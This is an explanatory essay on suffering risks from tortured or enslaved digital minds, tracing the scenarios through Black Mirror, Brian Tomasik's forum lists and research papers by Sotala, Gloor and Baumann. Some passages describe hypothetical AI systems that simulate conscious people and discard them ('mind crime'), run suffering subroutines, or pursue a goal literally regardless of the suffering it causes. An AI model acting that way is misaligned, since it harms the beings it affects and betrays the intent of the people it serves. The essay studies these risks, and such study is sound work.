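# Images of tortured and enslaved digital copies in the case for reducing suffering risks

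## What suffering risks are and why digital copies figure in them

In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, a woman named Greta pays for a digital copy of her mind to run her house. The copy believes she is Greta and refuses to work. A technician, Matt, speeds up the copy's clock so that she spends months alone in an empty room while he waits a few seconds, and after that she obeys.

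People who work on suffering risks, or s-risks, have used scenes of this kind to explain what they want to prevent. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They worry about the same treatment of billions or trillions of copies, or of minds much stranger than Greta's, since the suffering of a single copy would fall far short of that scale.

Concern about s-risks usually draws on two moral ideas, suffering-focused ethics and longtermism. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. The strictest is negative utilitarianism, on which reducing suffering is the only moral aim. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes milder versions, which accept that happiness has value but deny that more of it can easily make up for severe suffering. Longtermism is the view that improving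 the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page supports this view on the grounds that suffering matters equally whenever it happens and that the vast majority of sentient beings can be expected to live in the future. A person can reject both ideas and still want to avoid s-risks, since nearly every plausible value system counts astronomical suffering as bad, but people disagree about what to give up to avoid it.

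Suffering risks compete for attention mainly with existential risks, or x-risks. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) counted any risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The two categories partly overlap. In Baumann's examples, an empty universe is only an x-risk, while uncontrolled AI could be both. A flourishing civilisation whose software contained suffering programs would be only an s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives a numerical version, in which some event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. There would be one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but still more suffering in total than has ever occurred on Earth.

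### The grid of scope and severity

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted risks into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car was personal and endurable, a fatal car crash was personal and terminal, and a genocide was local and terminal. Existential risks were those that were both global and terminal. For a single person, Bostrom grouped death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence together as terminal, and the grid had no separate category for anything worse than death.

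In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom enlarged the grid. He extended scope to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations, and made "crushing" the top grade of severity. He also added two words in brackets, "cosmic" beyond the end of the scope axis and "hellish" beyond the end of the severity axis. In a note, he wrote that on some theories of value there are states much worse than nonexistence, such as horrible incurable diseases, and that the paper would not explore them.

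S-risk advocates took up the bracketed corner of the grid. They rely on a comparison from a talk by Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute, a research group working on s-risks. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) compares Bostrom's example of a fatal car crash with being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape, which is arguably worse. Both happen to one person, so they have the same scope and differ only in severity. If the torture's scope grew to include all sentient life in the universe, it would be an s-risk, at the far corner of the grid.

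S-risks have this placement by definition. It makes them the worst risks if they happen, but it doesn't show how likely they are, because probability would need a third axis. The "hellish" column is also less extreme than its name suggests, since Daniel put the severity of s-risks at roughly that of factory farming.

### Why the victims are so often software

An s-risk could arise without computers, for example if people spread wild animals to other planets, along with the hunger and disease they endure. Baumann explains that the examples still tend to involve artificial minds because so many such minds could exist.

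A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer. An emulation, also called an upload or em, is a digital mind modeled on a particular brain. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's description of the procedure, in which engineers would scan a brain in detail and build a software model with essentially the same internal causal structure. Nobody has done this with a human brain. The arguments assume that if somebody did, the emulation would think and feel as the original person did.

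Such a mind would be easy to multiply, because software can be copied exactly and quickly if the hardware is available. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. They also think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, because computer clocks tick millions of times more often than neurons fire. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would experience almost three years in one calendar day.

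An emulation also could not leave, and anyone with access to its computer could erase it, alter it or copy it in secret. Chomanski compares its position to that of a very small child, except that the emulation may be dependent for its whole existence and may have an adult's mind. Complaining would not help much if the operator could switch off the sound, and some digital minds might have no language to complain in. Daniel calls these minds "voiceless", and the fear is that people would make them suffer without noticing.

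### One victim, multiplied

Some invented figures show how these properties combine. Take one emulation in distress, make a million copies, run each at a thousand times normal speed, and leave the computer on for a day:

1,000,000 copies × 1,000 (speed-up) × 24 hours = 24 billion subjective hours

That comes to about 2.7 million years of distress each day, or a billion years of distress each year.

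This is still not an s-risk. The eight billion people now alive together experience eight billion years every calendar year, and the Earth's past suffering includes that of animals over hundreds of millions of years. But there could be more than one such computer. A million of them would produce 10^15 subjective years per calendar year, 125,000 times as many as all living people, and all from copies of a single person. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Digital Minds*, the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley similarly concluded that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the biological suffering in the planet's history.

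The available hardware limits how many copies can run and how fast. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling an emulation's speed would take close to double the hardware, at least until speeds become very high. A thousand copies at normal speed would therefore need about as much hardware as one copy at a thousand times normal speed. The scale of suffering depends on how much computing power somebody devotes to minds in distress. Bostrom estimated in a 2013 paper that the accessible universe could support at least 10^54 years of emulated human life.

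Bostrom used that number to argue for preventing extinction, assuming that the lives would usually be good ones. The multiplication applies to both bliss and torment, and Shulman and Bostrom devote most of their paper to how much well-being digital minds might enjoy. To justify prioritizing s-risks, an advocate must also either argue that suffering matters more morally than well-being or give a reason to expect a lot of suffering.

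The sum also assumes that the copies are conscious. If they aren't, it comes to zero whatever the other figures are. Baumann defends the possibility with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces the neurons of a living brain one at a time with equivalent chips. It is hard to say which replacement would end feeling. Chomanski reports an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on the way it converts information between electrical and chemical form. A model that left this out could behave like Greta and feel nothing. A guide on LessWrong, updated in January 2026, says that neither cognitive science nor philosophy can yet settle such questions, though most surveyed experts gave at least even odds that AI systems with subjective experience could emerge by 2050.

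Doubt about whether digital copies would be conscious only partly weakens the argument. *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares the situation to two pest exterminators who hear what might be a knock from inside the building they have just sealed. They have a reason to stop even if they aren't certain that somebody is inside. In the invented example, a ten per cent chance that the copies are conscious would still leave an expected 2.4 billion hours of distress. The expected total can remain large even after a large discount for doubt, which is part of why the argument is persuasive and also part of why people are suspicious of it.

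The other two factors are also open to dispute. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues against the intuitive idea that a pain is worse for you because it feels longer, when clock time and everything else are the same. If clock time is the right measure, the speed-up no longer counts, and the day's total shrinks from 2.7 million years to about 2,700. A footnote in Shulman and Bostrom leaves unclear whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one. Someone who thinks identical experiences count only once would also lower the factor of a million for the copies.

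### Minds inside other programs

Emulations are the easiest digital minds to picture, but much of the s-risk literature concerns minds that nobody set out to create. Mind crime is Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for harm to conscious minds that an AI simulates within its own computation. In the example on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, an AI tries to predict human behaviour by simulating people in such detail that they are conscious. It puts them through whatever situations it needs to test and then discards them. The AI could do all of this without affecting anything outside its own computer.

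A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger program that might be able to suffer. *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, an essay on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, says that people typically use the term for components too simple to speak up for themselves. Even a simulated paradise might contain them. Its inhabitants could be blissful while the signals in their minds that failed to control their behavior amounted to small frustrated agents. Tomasik is undecided whether enormous numbers of these would deserve a lot of moral weight or only a trivial amount.

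In both cases the suffering would be incidental, a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Agential s-risks involve an agent who inflicts suffering on purpose. A stark example is a simulated hell, a virtual environment whose operators make digital minds suffer, for example as punishment.

### Two fictions

The two works of fiction that s-risk writers cite most are about deliberate cruelty. Besides Greta's story, "White Christmas" includes one in which Matt tricks the digital copy of a murder suspect into confessing. A police officer then leaves the copy running over the Christmas holiday, experiencing a thousand years per minute, shut in with the same pop song on repeat.

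Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) is set in a galaxy where several civilisations record the minds of their dead and send some of those minds to virtual hells, partly to frighten the living into behaving well. Defenders and opponents of the hells have agreed to settle the dispute by a simulated war, which threatens to spread to the real world. Two academics enter one of the hells to gather evidence against it, and only one gets out.

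The officer in "White Christmas" acts on a whim. In Banks's novel the torture is public policy, and respectable people argue for keeping it.

### The organisations

Much of the writing on s-risks comes from a few small groups within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. One of these groups, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), dates from July 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, and was working from Berlin in 2017.

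In March 2020 FRI, by then in London, became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and the group stopped using the EAF brand. CLR used the word "suffering" in its new tagline and mission statement but not in its name. It explained that academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or with activism on near-term causes (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025 (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Transparency*). CLR now mainly researches conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems.

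The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a separate organisation with a very similar aim. Tobias Baumann, who wrote the FAQ on s-risks, founded it with Magnus Vinding in 2020.

### Three uses of an image

A writer can use a scene like Greta's to illustrate a concept, to support a probability estimate or to move the reader to act. An objection that rules out one use may not apply to another.

An illustration only has to share the relevant features with the thing it stands for, so it is no objection that *Black Mirror* is just television. Daniel presented Greta's story as an illustration of this kind and said it was virtually certain never to happen.

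The same reply is good if the scene is meant to show that such things are likely. Fiction is poor evidence about the future, and vivid detail makes it worse, because each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. A better argument relies on the number of scenarios. If ten independent scenarios each have a one per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is nearly ten per cent. But the one per cent estimate has to be justified, and how frightening a scenario is has no bearing on how likely it is.

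Whether the images move people to act is harder to judge, because it depends on what readers go on to do. One reason to try is that, as CLR's 2016 paper points out, s-risks often involve unusual or small minds, which are less likely to evoke empathy. Greta has a face, a voice and firm preferences, all of which a subroutine lacks. A reader who feels for Greta may come to care about digital minds in general, or may only become horrified at the idea of being copied.

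## Brian Tomasik's lists of dystopian futures, from 2011

Three years before "White Christmas", the computer scientist Brian Tomasik wrote a short list of ways the future could contain a great deal of suffering. He posted it in December 2011 on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, after Robert Wiblin asked for examples. Tomasik, who later co-founded FRI, kept revising the list, and it became the essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011). He last updated the essay in July 2019, and it leaves out the most gruesome parts of the forum version.

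People on Felicifia were already worried about such futures. In April 2011, *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?*, a post by the pseudonymous member Hedonic Treader (2011), cited an estimate that space colonisation could add 10^41 years of life and asked whether those years would be good or would include 10^30 to 10^40 torture victims. The post didn't explain who would torture them or why. Tomasik's list gave some explanations, but few of them involved torturers.

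### The original scenarios

In the first scenario, wild animals spread to other planets, and perhaps throughout the galaxy. Tomasik expected that most sentient creatures would never become superintelligent, so a vast number of planets would stay as full of suffering as nature on Earth.

In the second, post-humans with enormous computing power run simulations whose inhabitants can feel. Some are ancestor simulations, which re-create the past, including its torture chambers, its death camps and the mental illnesses of billions of people. Scientists also simulate creatures that might have evolved but never did. Tomasik imagined trillions upon trillions of reinforcement learners, programs that learn from reward and punishment, self-aware enough to feel the terror of being eaten by a cat.

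The third scenario is suffering subroutines, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman. If these subroutines proved very useful in large computations, their owners would keep using them because they cared more about profit and power than pity. Shulman added that a civilisation without competitive pressure might avoid this out of kindness.

Nobody in these scenarios wants anyone to suffer. The post-humans want to recreate the past accurately, including its death camps, the scientists want data, and the engineers want efficient computation.

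Tomasik first mentioned sadists in March 2013, when he added a passage on why post-humans might run simulations. He listed fun, beauty, experiments and pets, then briefly noted that sadists might run tortured simulations. He also considered a world controlled by a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Sadists there might simulate the destruction of paperclips, which didn't worry him. In another forum post, which he was revising that month, he warned of "figurative and literal hells" and of savage ideologies, such as religious fundamentalism, taking control of huge amounts of computing power.

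By 2019 Tomasik had removed the torture chambers, the death camps and the sadists from the essay, without explaining why. The number of simulated learners had grown to decillions (a decillion is 10^33), and they now felt pleasure as well as pain. He had also added a scenario in which an AI facing a rival might plan a war the way some game-playing programs choose a move, by playing out many possible continuations. The simulations might be so detailed that the combatants in them could suffer, which is close to what Bostrom calls mind crime. This may be as bad as anything in the 2011 list, although a search algorithm is less readily horrifying than a death camp.

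### Would anyone need the suffering?

The best early objections came from the April thread, eight months before the list. A member called DanielLC thought people were unlikely to build a society in which they were unhappy if they had the power to do otherwise. DanielLC added that they might well give animals bad lives, but wouldn't waste limited energy on wildlife.

Hedonic Treader brought up emulated workers, whom Robin Hanson had pictured working long hours for bare subsistence, and asked how much of their work could be motivated by rewards and how much would need punishment. If pleasure of varying strength can motivate a mind as well as pain does, a civilisation has no practical reason to use pain. The one exception Hedonic Treader allowed was torture as a threat in a conflict.

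Jesper Östman replied that dedicated workaholics get far more done than suffering slaves. Competition among emulations should therefore favour workers who like their jobs, and Hanson himself expected emulated workers to be happy. Östman was more worried that crude training by reward and punishment might be the best way to get high-quality work. Tomasik agreed that this was what he had in mind.

I think of Östman's point as a reply to one kind of image only.

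The owner of an enslaved emulation has a reason to keep her happy, because a happy worker would produce more. That reason doesn't help the people in an ancestor simulation, because an accurate re-creation of history has to include the misery.

### What the 70 per cent refers to

Tomasik did not assign probabilities to the individual scenarios. He offered the 2011 list to get people's imaginations going and said he wasn't claiming that it covered most of the likely futures. He did estimate the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents, putting it at about 75 per cent in March 2013. The essay now gives a figure of about 70 per cent.

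That figure does not include happiness. In *My beliefs*, Stafforini was puzzled by Tomasik's answer to a question about "net suffering", because agents who strongly prefer happiness would be shaping the future. Tomasik explained that he had worded the question badly and had meant suffering caused minus suffering prevented. Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, had already put the chance that colonisation would raise suffering above its earlier level at 99 per cent. The two disagreed much less about how much suffering to expect than about whether happiness could make up for it.

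Tomasik reached his estimate by pairing each way colonisation could reduce suffering with a way it could increase it. Humans might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, while Earth's animals certainly exist and humans could spread them. Humans might persuade aliens to treat the minds in their simulations better, but humans would also run their own simulations, with minds more like ours and so more likely to be sentient. He gave digital minds more weight than animals because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and computers could use far more of it.

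Most of the remaining 30 per cent depends on what aliens would do if humans didn't colonise space. In one of the essay's examples, humans would cause half a unit of suffering by colonising our region, and aliens would cause one unit if they colonised it instead. If humans were sure to stay in control, they should colonise whenever the chance of aliens coming instead was above 50 per cent. But if there is an even chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition takes over and causes a full unit, the expected harm rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance of aliens coming would have to exceed 75 per cent. Tomasik found a probability that high hard to defend.

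Some people would rather let humanity survive and decide about colonisation later, when it knows more. Tomasik answered that future people would probably decide badly, since most of them would use any new source of computing power to run more minds. A later essay with the opposite outlook, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also finds little value in waiting, because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could today.

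The hells did affect one of his calculations, in the darker forum post. There Tomasik asked whether preventing nuclear war would be good or bad for someone who wants less suffering. Preventing it would make colonisation slightly more likely, but a civilisation that had been damaged by war might treat its simulated minds more cruelly. He supposed that war would make the future 5 per cent worse on average, and noted that a 0.5 per cent chance of a future eleven times as bad would be enough for that. The harms and benefits cancelled out exactly, and he admitted that he had rigged the numbers to make them do so. In an update of 19 March 2013, he said he had become less convinced by the argument.

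### A minute of torture as a unit of measurement

Tomasik also used torture to measure how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering, most clearly in a LessWrong discussion under *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, 2013). A commenter pointed out that even Tomasik expected the future to hold between 2 and 50 times as much happiness as suffering, if one trades them off at ordinary rates. Tomasik agreed that the range was reasonable for normal people's rates but called the rates themselves "insane". His example was accepting a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life.

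His own price was much higher. In December 2012 he had written that he would want thousands of years of happy life in return for one minute of burning at the stake. To see what difference this makes, take the most optimistic end of the range, with 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and let the ordinary rate be one week of good life per minute of torture. A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so someone with Tomasik's preferences would count the same suffering about 52,000 times as heavily:

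Ordinary rate: 50 − 1 = +49

Tomasik's rate: 50 − 52,000 = −51,950

Both lines describe the same future. The verdict changes when a minute of torture counts as much as 50 weeks of good life. At the pessimistic end of the range, with only twice as much happiness as suffering, the threshold is two weeks.

This sum treats all future suffering as being as bad as torture, which is unfair to Tomasik's opponents. A person might demand a thousand years for a minute at the stake and still weigh a headache as everyone else does. Suppose that only a thousandth of the suffering, as ordinary people would count it, is torture. The total is then 0.999 + 52, or about 53 units against 50 of happiness, and the future is still slightly bad. So for someone with these preferences, the torture chambers in the ancestor simulations can determine whether the future is good or bad overall, even if they hold only a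 small share of the population.

Other commenters questioned the word "insane". One said that Tomasik only meant a rate very different from his own, and that he admitted having no reason to favour his own over anybody else's. Another suggested that people come closer to his rate when they think about helping others than when they think about themselves. The reply gave three counterexamples: people don't put down a pet with a painful injury that a vet can easily treat, they don't campaign against childbirth because it hurts, and they don't think one case of torture is worse than many deaths that cut happy lives short.

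One participant in the discussion also said that the philosopher David Pearce holds that no amount of pleasure can outweigh pain of a certain severity. Tomasik took up a similar question in June 2013 in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, named after Ursula Le Guin's story about a happy city that depends on the perpetual misery of one child.

In December 2012, Shulman wrote a long rebuttal to Tomasik's forum post. Tomasik replied that it made him more hopeful about the future by the standards of people less troubled than he is by burning at the stake, but that most of its points made no difference to negative-leaning utilitarians like himself. In another blog post that year, which Knutsson (2017) discusses, Shulman argued that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. If so, the exchange rate between the two would matter even more.

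### Making peace with the colonisers

In the darker forum post, Tomasik wrote that if he had a button to stop post-humans from colonising the galaxy and had to decide at once, he would press it. But he thought someone would probably colonise space whatever suffering reducers did, and that the people who kept developing the technology would end up with most of the power. He therefore recommended a bargain in which suffering reducers stop opposing colonisation and the colonisers take more care to prevent suffering. That would give suffering reducers a good chance of getting part of what they want, rather than a tiny chance of getting all of it. It would also work out well if he was wrong and colonisation turned out to reduce suffering. He credited Shulman with persuading him of this, after some initial resistance.

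Tomasik supported this with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. The most successful programs were never the first to exploit. He concluded that suffering reducers should also start by cooperating, and should retaliate temporarily only if the other side showed no concern for suffering at all.

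Another reason was Tomasik's fear that suffering reducers could become "a despised group", much as the Unabomber had tainted critics of technology and PETA's antics had embarrassed other animal advocates. Nearly everyone already wants to prevent suffering, and hostility could waste that goodwill.

The essay's tone fits the advice. Tomasik often writes "may" and "plausibly", and he states his doubts next to his estimates. The opening is more dramatic. It quotes a writer who wants humanity to carry life from star to star, then C. S. Lewis praying that humanity never leaves Earth. Tomasik admits in a footnote that he included the first quotation partly for rhetorical effect.

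Tomasik did not expect the subject to be very popular. In March 2013 he guessed that if suffering reducers brought four new people into effective altruism, three might end up working for a big, happy future and only one for less suffering. He thought saving the world was cooler, and utopias were more hopeful than post-humans doing nasty things to each other. When a reader described reading one of his articles as the most painful experience of their life, he apologised and said that several people had reacted badly to his discussions of suffering. He still thought it better on the whole for people to encounter such ideas, even if some were left too distressed to act.

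### When the reader may be one of the copies

The ancestor simulations in Tomasik's 2011 lists would affect others in the far future, but if such simulations are common, people alive today may be inside one. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one.

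In *The simulation argument and human extinction*, Stafforini (2013) used this to question the importance of preventing extinction. If humanity is about to die out anyway, there is little to save. If we live in a simulation, its operators might restart it after we killed ourselves. Extinction would be as bad as people feared only if nobody ran ancestor simulations. Aron Vallinder replied that this hardly mattered, because giving each of the three possibilities a one-in-three chance would cut the value of preventing extinction to a third, which would still be astronomical.

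Tomasik developed Stafforini's idea in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). By "future fanaticism" he meant the belief that helping anyone now is negligible compared with influencing the far future, which he thought he had held from about 2006 to 2013. He answered replies like Vallinder's by arguing that a person's copies all make the same choice. If there are many simulated Earths, a good deed on this one also happens on all of them, but an attempt to improve the far future succeeds only on the real Earth, because most simulations would end long before then.

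His example of a short-term good deed was replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer in them. The far-future alternative was spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate whole ecosystems in detail. He compared the value of the two kinds of work with a formula:

far-future value ÷ short-term value = (T × D) ÷ (E/N + F)

T is how much more intense and controllable future experiences would be than present ones, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. E/N is the ratio of the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two to the amount a civilisation might eventually run on computers, and could be smaller than 10^-30. F is the share of that later experience that belongs to simulations of planets like ours shortly before they colonise space.

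Tomasik guessed 10^4 for T and 10^-3 for D, which multiply to 10. If nobody runs such simulations, F is zero and the far future matters at least 10^31 times as much as the present. With his guess of one in a million for F, the ratio drops to 10^7, so work on the far future would still be ten million times as valuable as work on the present.

He warned that other guesses could bring the ratio below 1. Changing F alone couldn't do this, because F is a fraction and can't exceed 1, so with his values for T and D the far future would still be at least about ten times as important. He justified his guess for T by supposing that 0.01 per cent of future experience might be a hundred million times as intense as ordinary life on Earth. Without those extreme experiences, T would be about 1, and the two kinds of work would be equally valuable if one part in a thousand of future experience belonged to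 simulated Earths.

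## How research papers and guides used the same scenarios, 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers at FRI, CLR and CRS reworked scenarios like Tomasik's into papers, guides and a book. They kept most of the scenarios but described them much more briefly. A world of simulated torture might get one line in a list, and the researchers usually tried to make arguments that didn't depend on any single item coming true.

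### A lottery with some bad tickets

In the introduction to the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 paper, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. They don't say who the unhappy beings are or what is happening to them. They only needed the numbers, to show that a future could fulfil humanity's potential and still include an s-risk.

If every being counts equally, Althaus and Gloor's example has ten billion times as much happiness as suffering. This is oddly optimistic, because they reject a much lower ratio in a footnote. They report there that some notable effective altruists had privately estimated a million times as much happiness as suffering in the future, and they call this far too high. The example is not a forecast, and the high ratio does not weaken it, since it is meant to persuade even optimists.

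Their definition of an s-risk also differs from the one that later became common. They compared the suffering an event would cause with the future suffering that people should expect and could influence, so an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings is a catastrophe if you expected 10^24 but hardly matters if you expected 10^30. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, instead compared an event's suffering with all the suffering on Earth so far.

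The images in the 2016 paper come in its second part, mostly in one sentence listing what a powerful AI without compassion might build: worker bots, factories, supercomputers that simulate ancestral Earths, and machinery for colonising space. Soon afterwards, the paper briefly warns that one side in a conflict might threaten to create suffering to extort the other. The only fiction is a passing comparison of the better futures to Le Guin's Omelas. Daniel, whose 2017 talk was for newcomers, referred people to this paper for more depth.

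The main argument does not depend on the worker bots. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few tickets are utopias, many are mixed and some are terrible. Buying more is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio at which you would trade one for the other. They recommend that people with suffering-focused values work on removing the terrible tickets.

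They argue that terrible outcomes are possible because an indifferent AI would cause vast suffering if even one action it found useful happened to involve it. Each scenario may be unlikely, but people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen.

This argument is weaker if the scenarios share an assumption. Ten independent scenarios with a 1 per cent chance each give nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one. But suppose all ten require software that can feel, the chance that software can feel is only 2 per cent, and each scenario would then have an even chance of happening. Each still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is just under 2 per cent, because none of them can happen if software can't feel. Adding more scenarios about suffering software would barely change that figure.

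### Workers on a treadmill

Sotala and Gloor's paper in the computing journal *Informatica* gave more space to the images. It also filled in the corner that Bostrom had left empty in his grid of risks. Its examples of "hellish" severity were extended torture followed by death for one person and a "global hellscape" for the whole world.

Their evidence that some lives are worse than death was much less lurid. They cited a study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. They admitted that the patients were judging these conditions in advance, which is different from living with them.

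Sotala and Gloor then separated three kinds of bad future. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point, and in a "pan-generational net suffering outcome" they do so over all of history. The future with 10^25 unhappy beings would be an astronomical suffering outcome but neither of the others.

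The two "net" categories are based on a sum in which a mostly happy life counts as +1 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. A century of torture therefore counts the same as a century of mild gloom, so the sum leaves out the severity of suffering that defines a hellscape.

The emulated workers appear in the paper's section on competition. Sotala and Gloor quote a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the reader is running on a steep treadmill with aching muscles, and the next break, more than 49 years away, will also be the reader's death. The passage works like fiction and is the paper's only vivid first-hand description of suffering.

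Bostrom argued that nobody knows whether happy minds would always be the most productive. Members of Felicifia had debated the same question in 2011, and Hanson had since argued in a book that emulations would work most of the time and generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's future is happy only because economic pressure happens to align with well-being in it, and that competition would favour anxiety if anxious workers were the most profitable.

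The argument about incentives does not depend on the treadmill. Nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. In the same way, a world could drift into producing suffering that almost nobody in it wants. Sotala and Gloor add that a good outcome requires many things to go right and can be spoiled by a single failure, and that psychologists have found that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones.

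The psychology is the weakest part of this argument because it describes human minds, and an engineer who can design a worker from scratch need not copy the human balance between good and bad. Sotala and Gloor also mention a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect, but they note that people can be satisfied with their lives and still have bad feelings. They conclude that unguided development could eventually produce massive suffering.

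### Fiction in the footnotes

In the short section on cruelty that follows, Sotala and Gloor imagine criminals whom a society keeps alive forever in order to torture them, slaves whose owners can heal them after every injury, and online fantasy games in which the monsters and villagers can feel. This section contains almost all of the paper's references to fiction. They mention the television series *Westworld* in parentheses and cite the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" in a footnote. Other footnotes, with warnings about disturbing content, cite Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and two lesser-known stories.

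The footnote on "White Christmas" understates the episode by mentioning solitary confinement for only thousands of years. At the officer's setting of a thousand years per minute, a single day of the holiday would last 1.44 million years.

Sotala and Gloor support the section with historical examples rather than these stories. Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tortured its own members, and one of the Columbine school shooters wrote at length about wanting to torture people. These cases are good evidence that some people enjoy cruelty, but much weaker evidence that such people will one day control enough computers to cause an s-risk.

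Players of today's games routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If those opponents could feel, a popular game might have far more victims than players. The players could cause this suffering through ignorance or indifference, without being sadists.

### Simulations run by a superintelligence

The paper's section on superintelligence covers mind crime and suffering subroutines. An AI might simulate people to study psychology, or re-run the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations, which could repeat all the animal suffering of the original. Sotala and Gloor consider what kinds of AI would cause mind crime or create suffering subroutines, and several of these aren't malicious.

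An AI might care only about humans, or only about its own goal. Its makers might also tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some owners would use theirs for cruelty. Even if only one in a million did, eight billion owners would mean 8,000 planets or galaxies used that way.

Even an AI with the goal of maximising happiness could be dangerous. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. If it took an extra day to design colonising robots that didn't suffer, the delay would lose 86,400 × 10^14, or about 8.6 × 10^18, potential lives. An AI that applied the estimate literally might send robots that suffered instead.

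They also suggest why an AI's workers might have bad feelings without good ones. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific reactions, while joy leads people to play, which builds skills and friendships. If an AI supplied its workers with everything they needed, their fear might be useful to it and their joy pointless. Compared with the treadmill, this more directly answers the claim that happy workers are better workers, but it depends on a theory about why humans have emotions.

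The paper's last danger is "flawed realization", in which an AI gets human values almost right. Some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs caused improper dreams, and an AI that learned its values from such people might consider the pain acceptable. Sotala and Gloor warn that a small error in a plan for utopia could cause more suffering than a goal completely unlike ours. A single mistake could make an AI with a full description of human values pursue the opposite. They mention Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI such a description.

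In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview about the paper, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala gave a simpler reason for concern that doesn't depend on any particular simulation. He said that humans run factory farms, but many also work hard to reform them. If an AI without anything like empathy controlled the world, nobody would be working for reform. Sotala also said that some people at FRI thought extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, though he added that this depended on many assumptions.

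### Sorting the scenarios by cause

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorted the scenarios by how the suffering comes about. He described incidental, agential, and natural s-risks, the last of which involve no powerful agent.

Incidental s-risks can come from production, research or entertainment. Baumann uses factory farming as his model for production, although he doesn't count it as an s-risk because its scale is not astronomical. He takes evolution's use of pain as a sign that programs might also learn better with negative signals, which advanced programs might feel as suffering. He lists sadism, hatred between groups, revenge and wartime threats under agential s-risks. He thinks these all become more dangerous when a cruel or narcissistic person holds power.

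Baumann worries least about natural s-risks. Wild animals might already be suffering on many planets, but nobody has found alien life, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, that would be an incidental s-risk.

Most of Tomasik's 2011 list is incidental, since hardly anybody in it wants anyone to suffer. Greta's story is harder to place. Matt wants an obedient housekeeper, so her suffering sounds incidental, but he uses it to make her obey. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni counts the suffering of slavery as mostly incidental but makes an exception for corporal punishment. On that view, Greta's months in the empty room are agential and any misery in the housework afterwards is incidental. Sotala and Gloor discussed violent games with characters that can feel under cruelty, while Baumann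 classes the characters' suffering as incidental, presumably because the players aren't trying to hurt anyone real.

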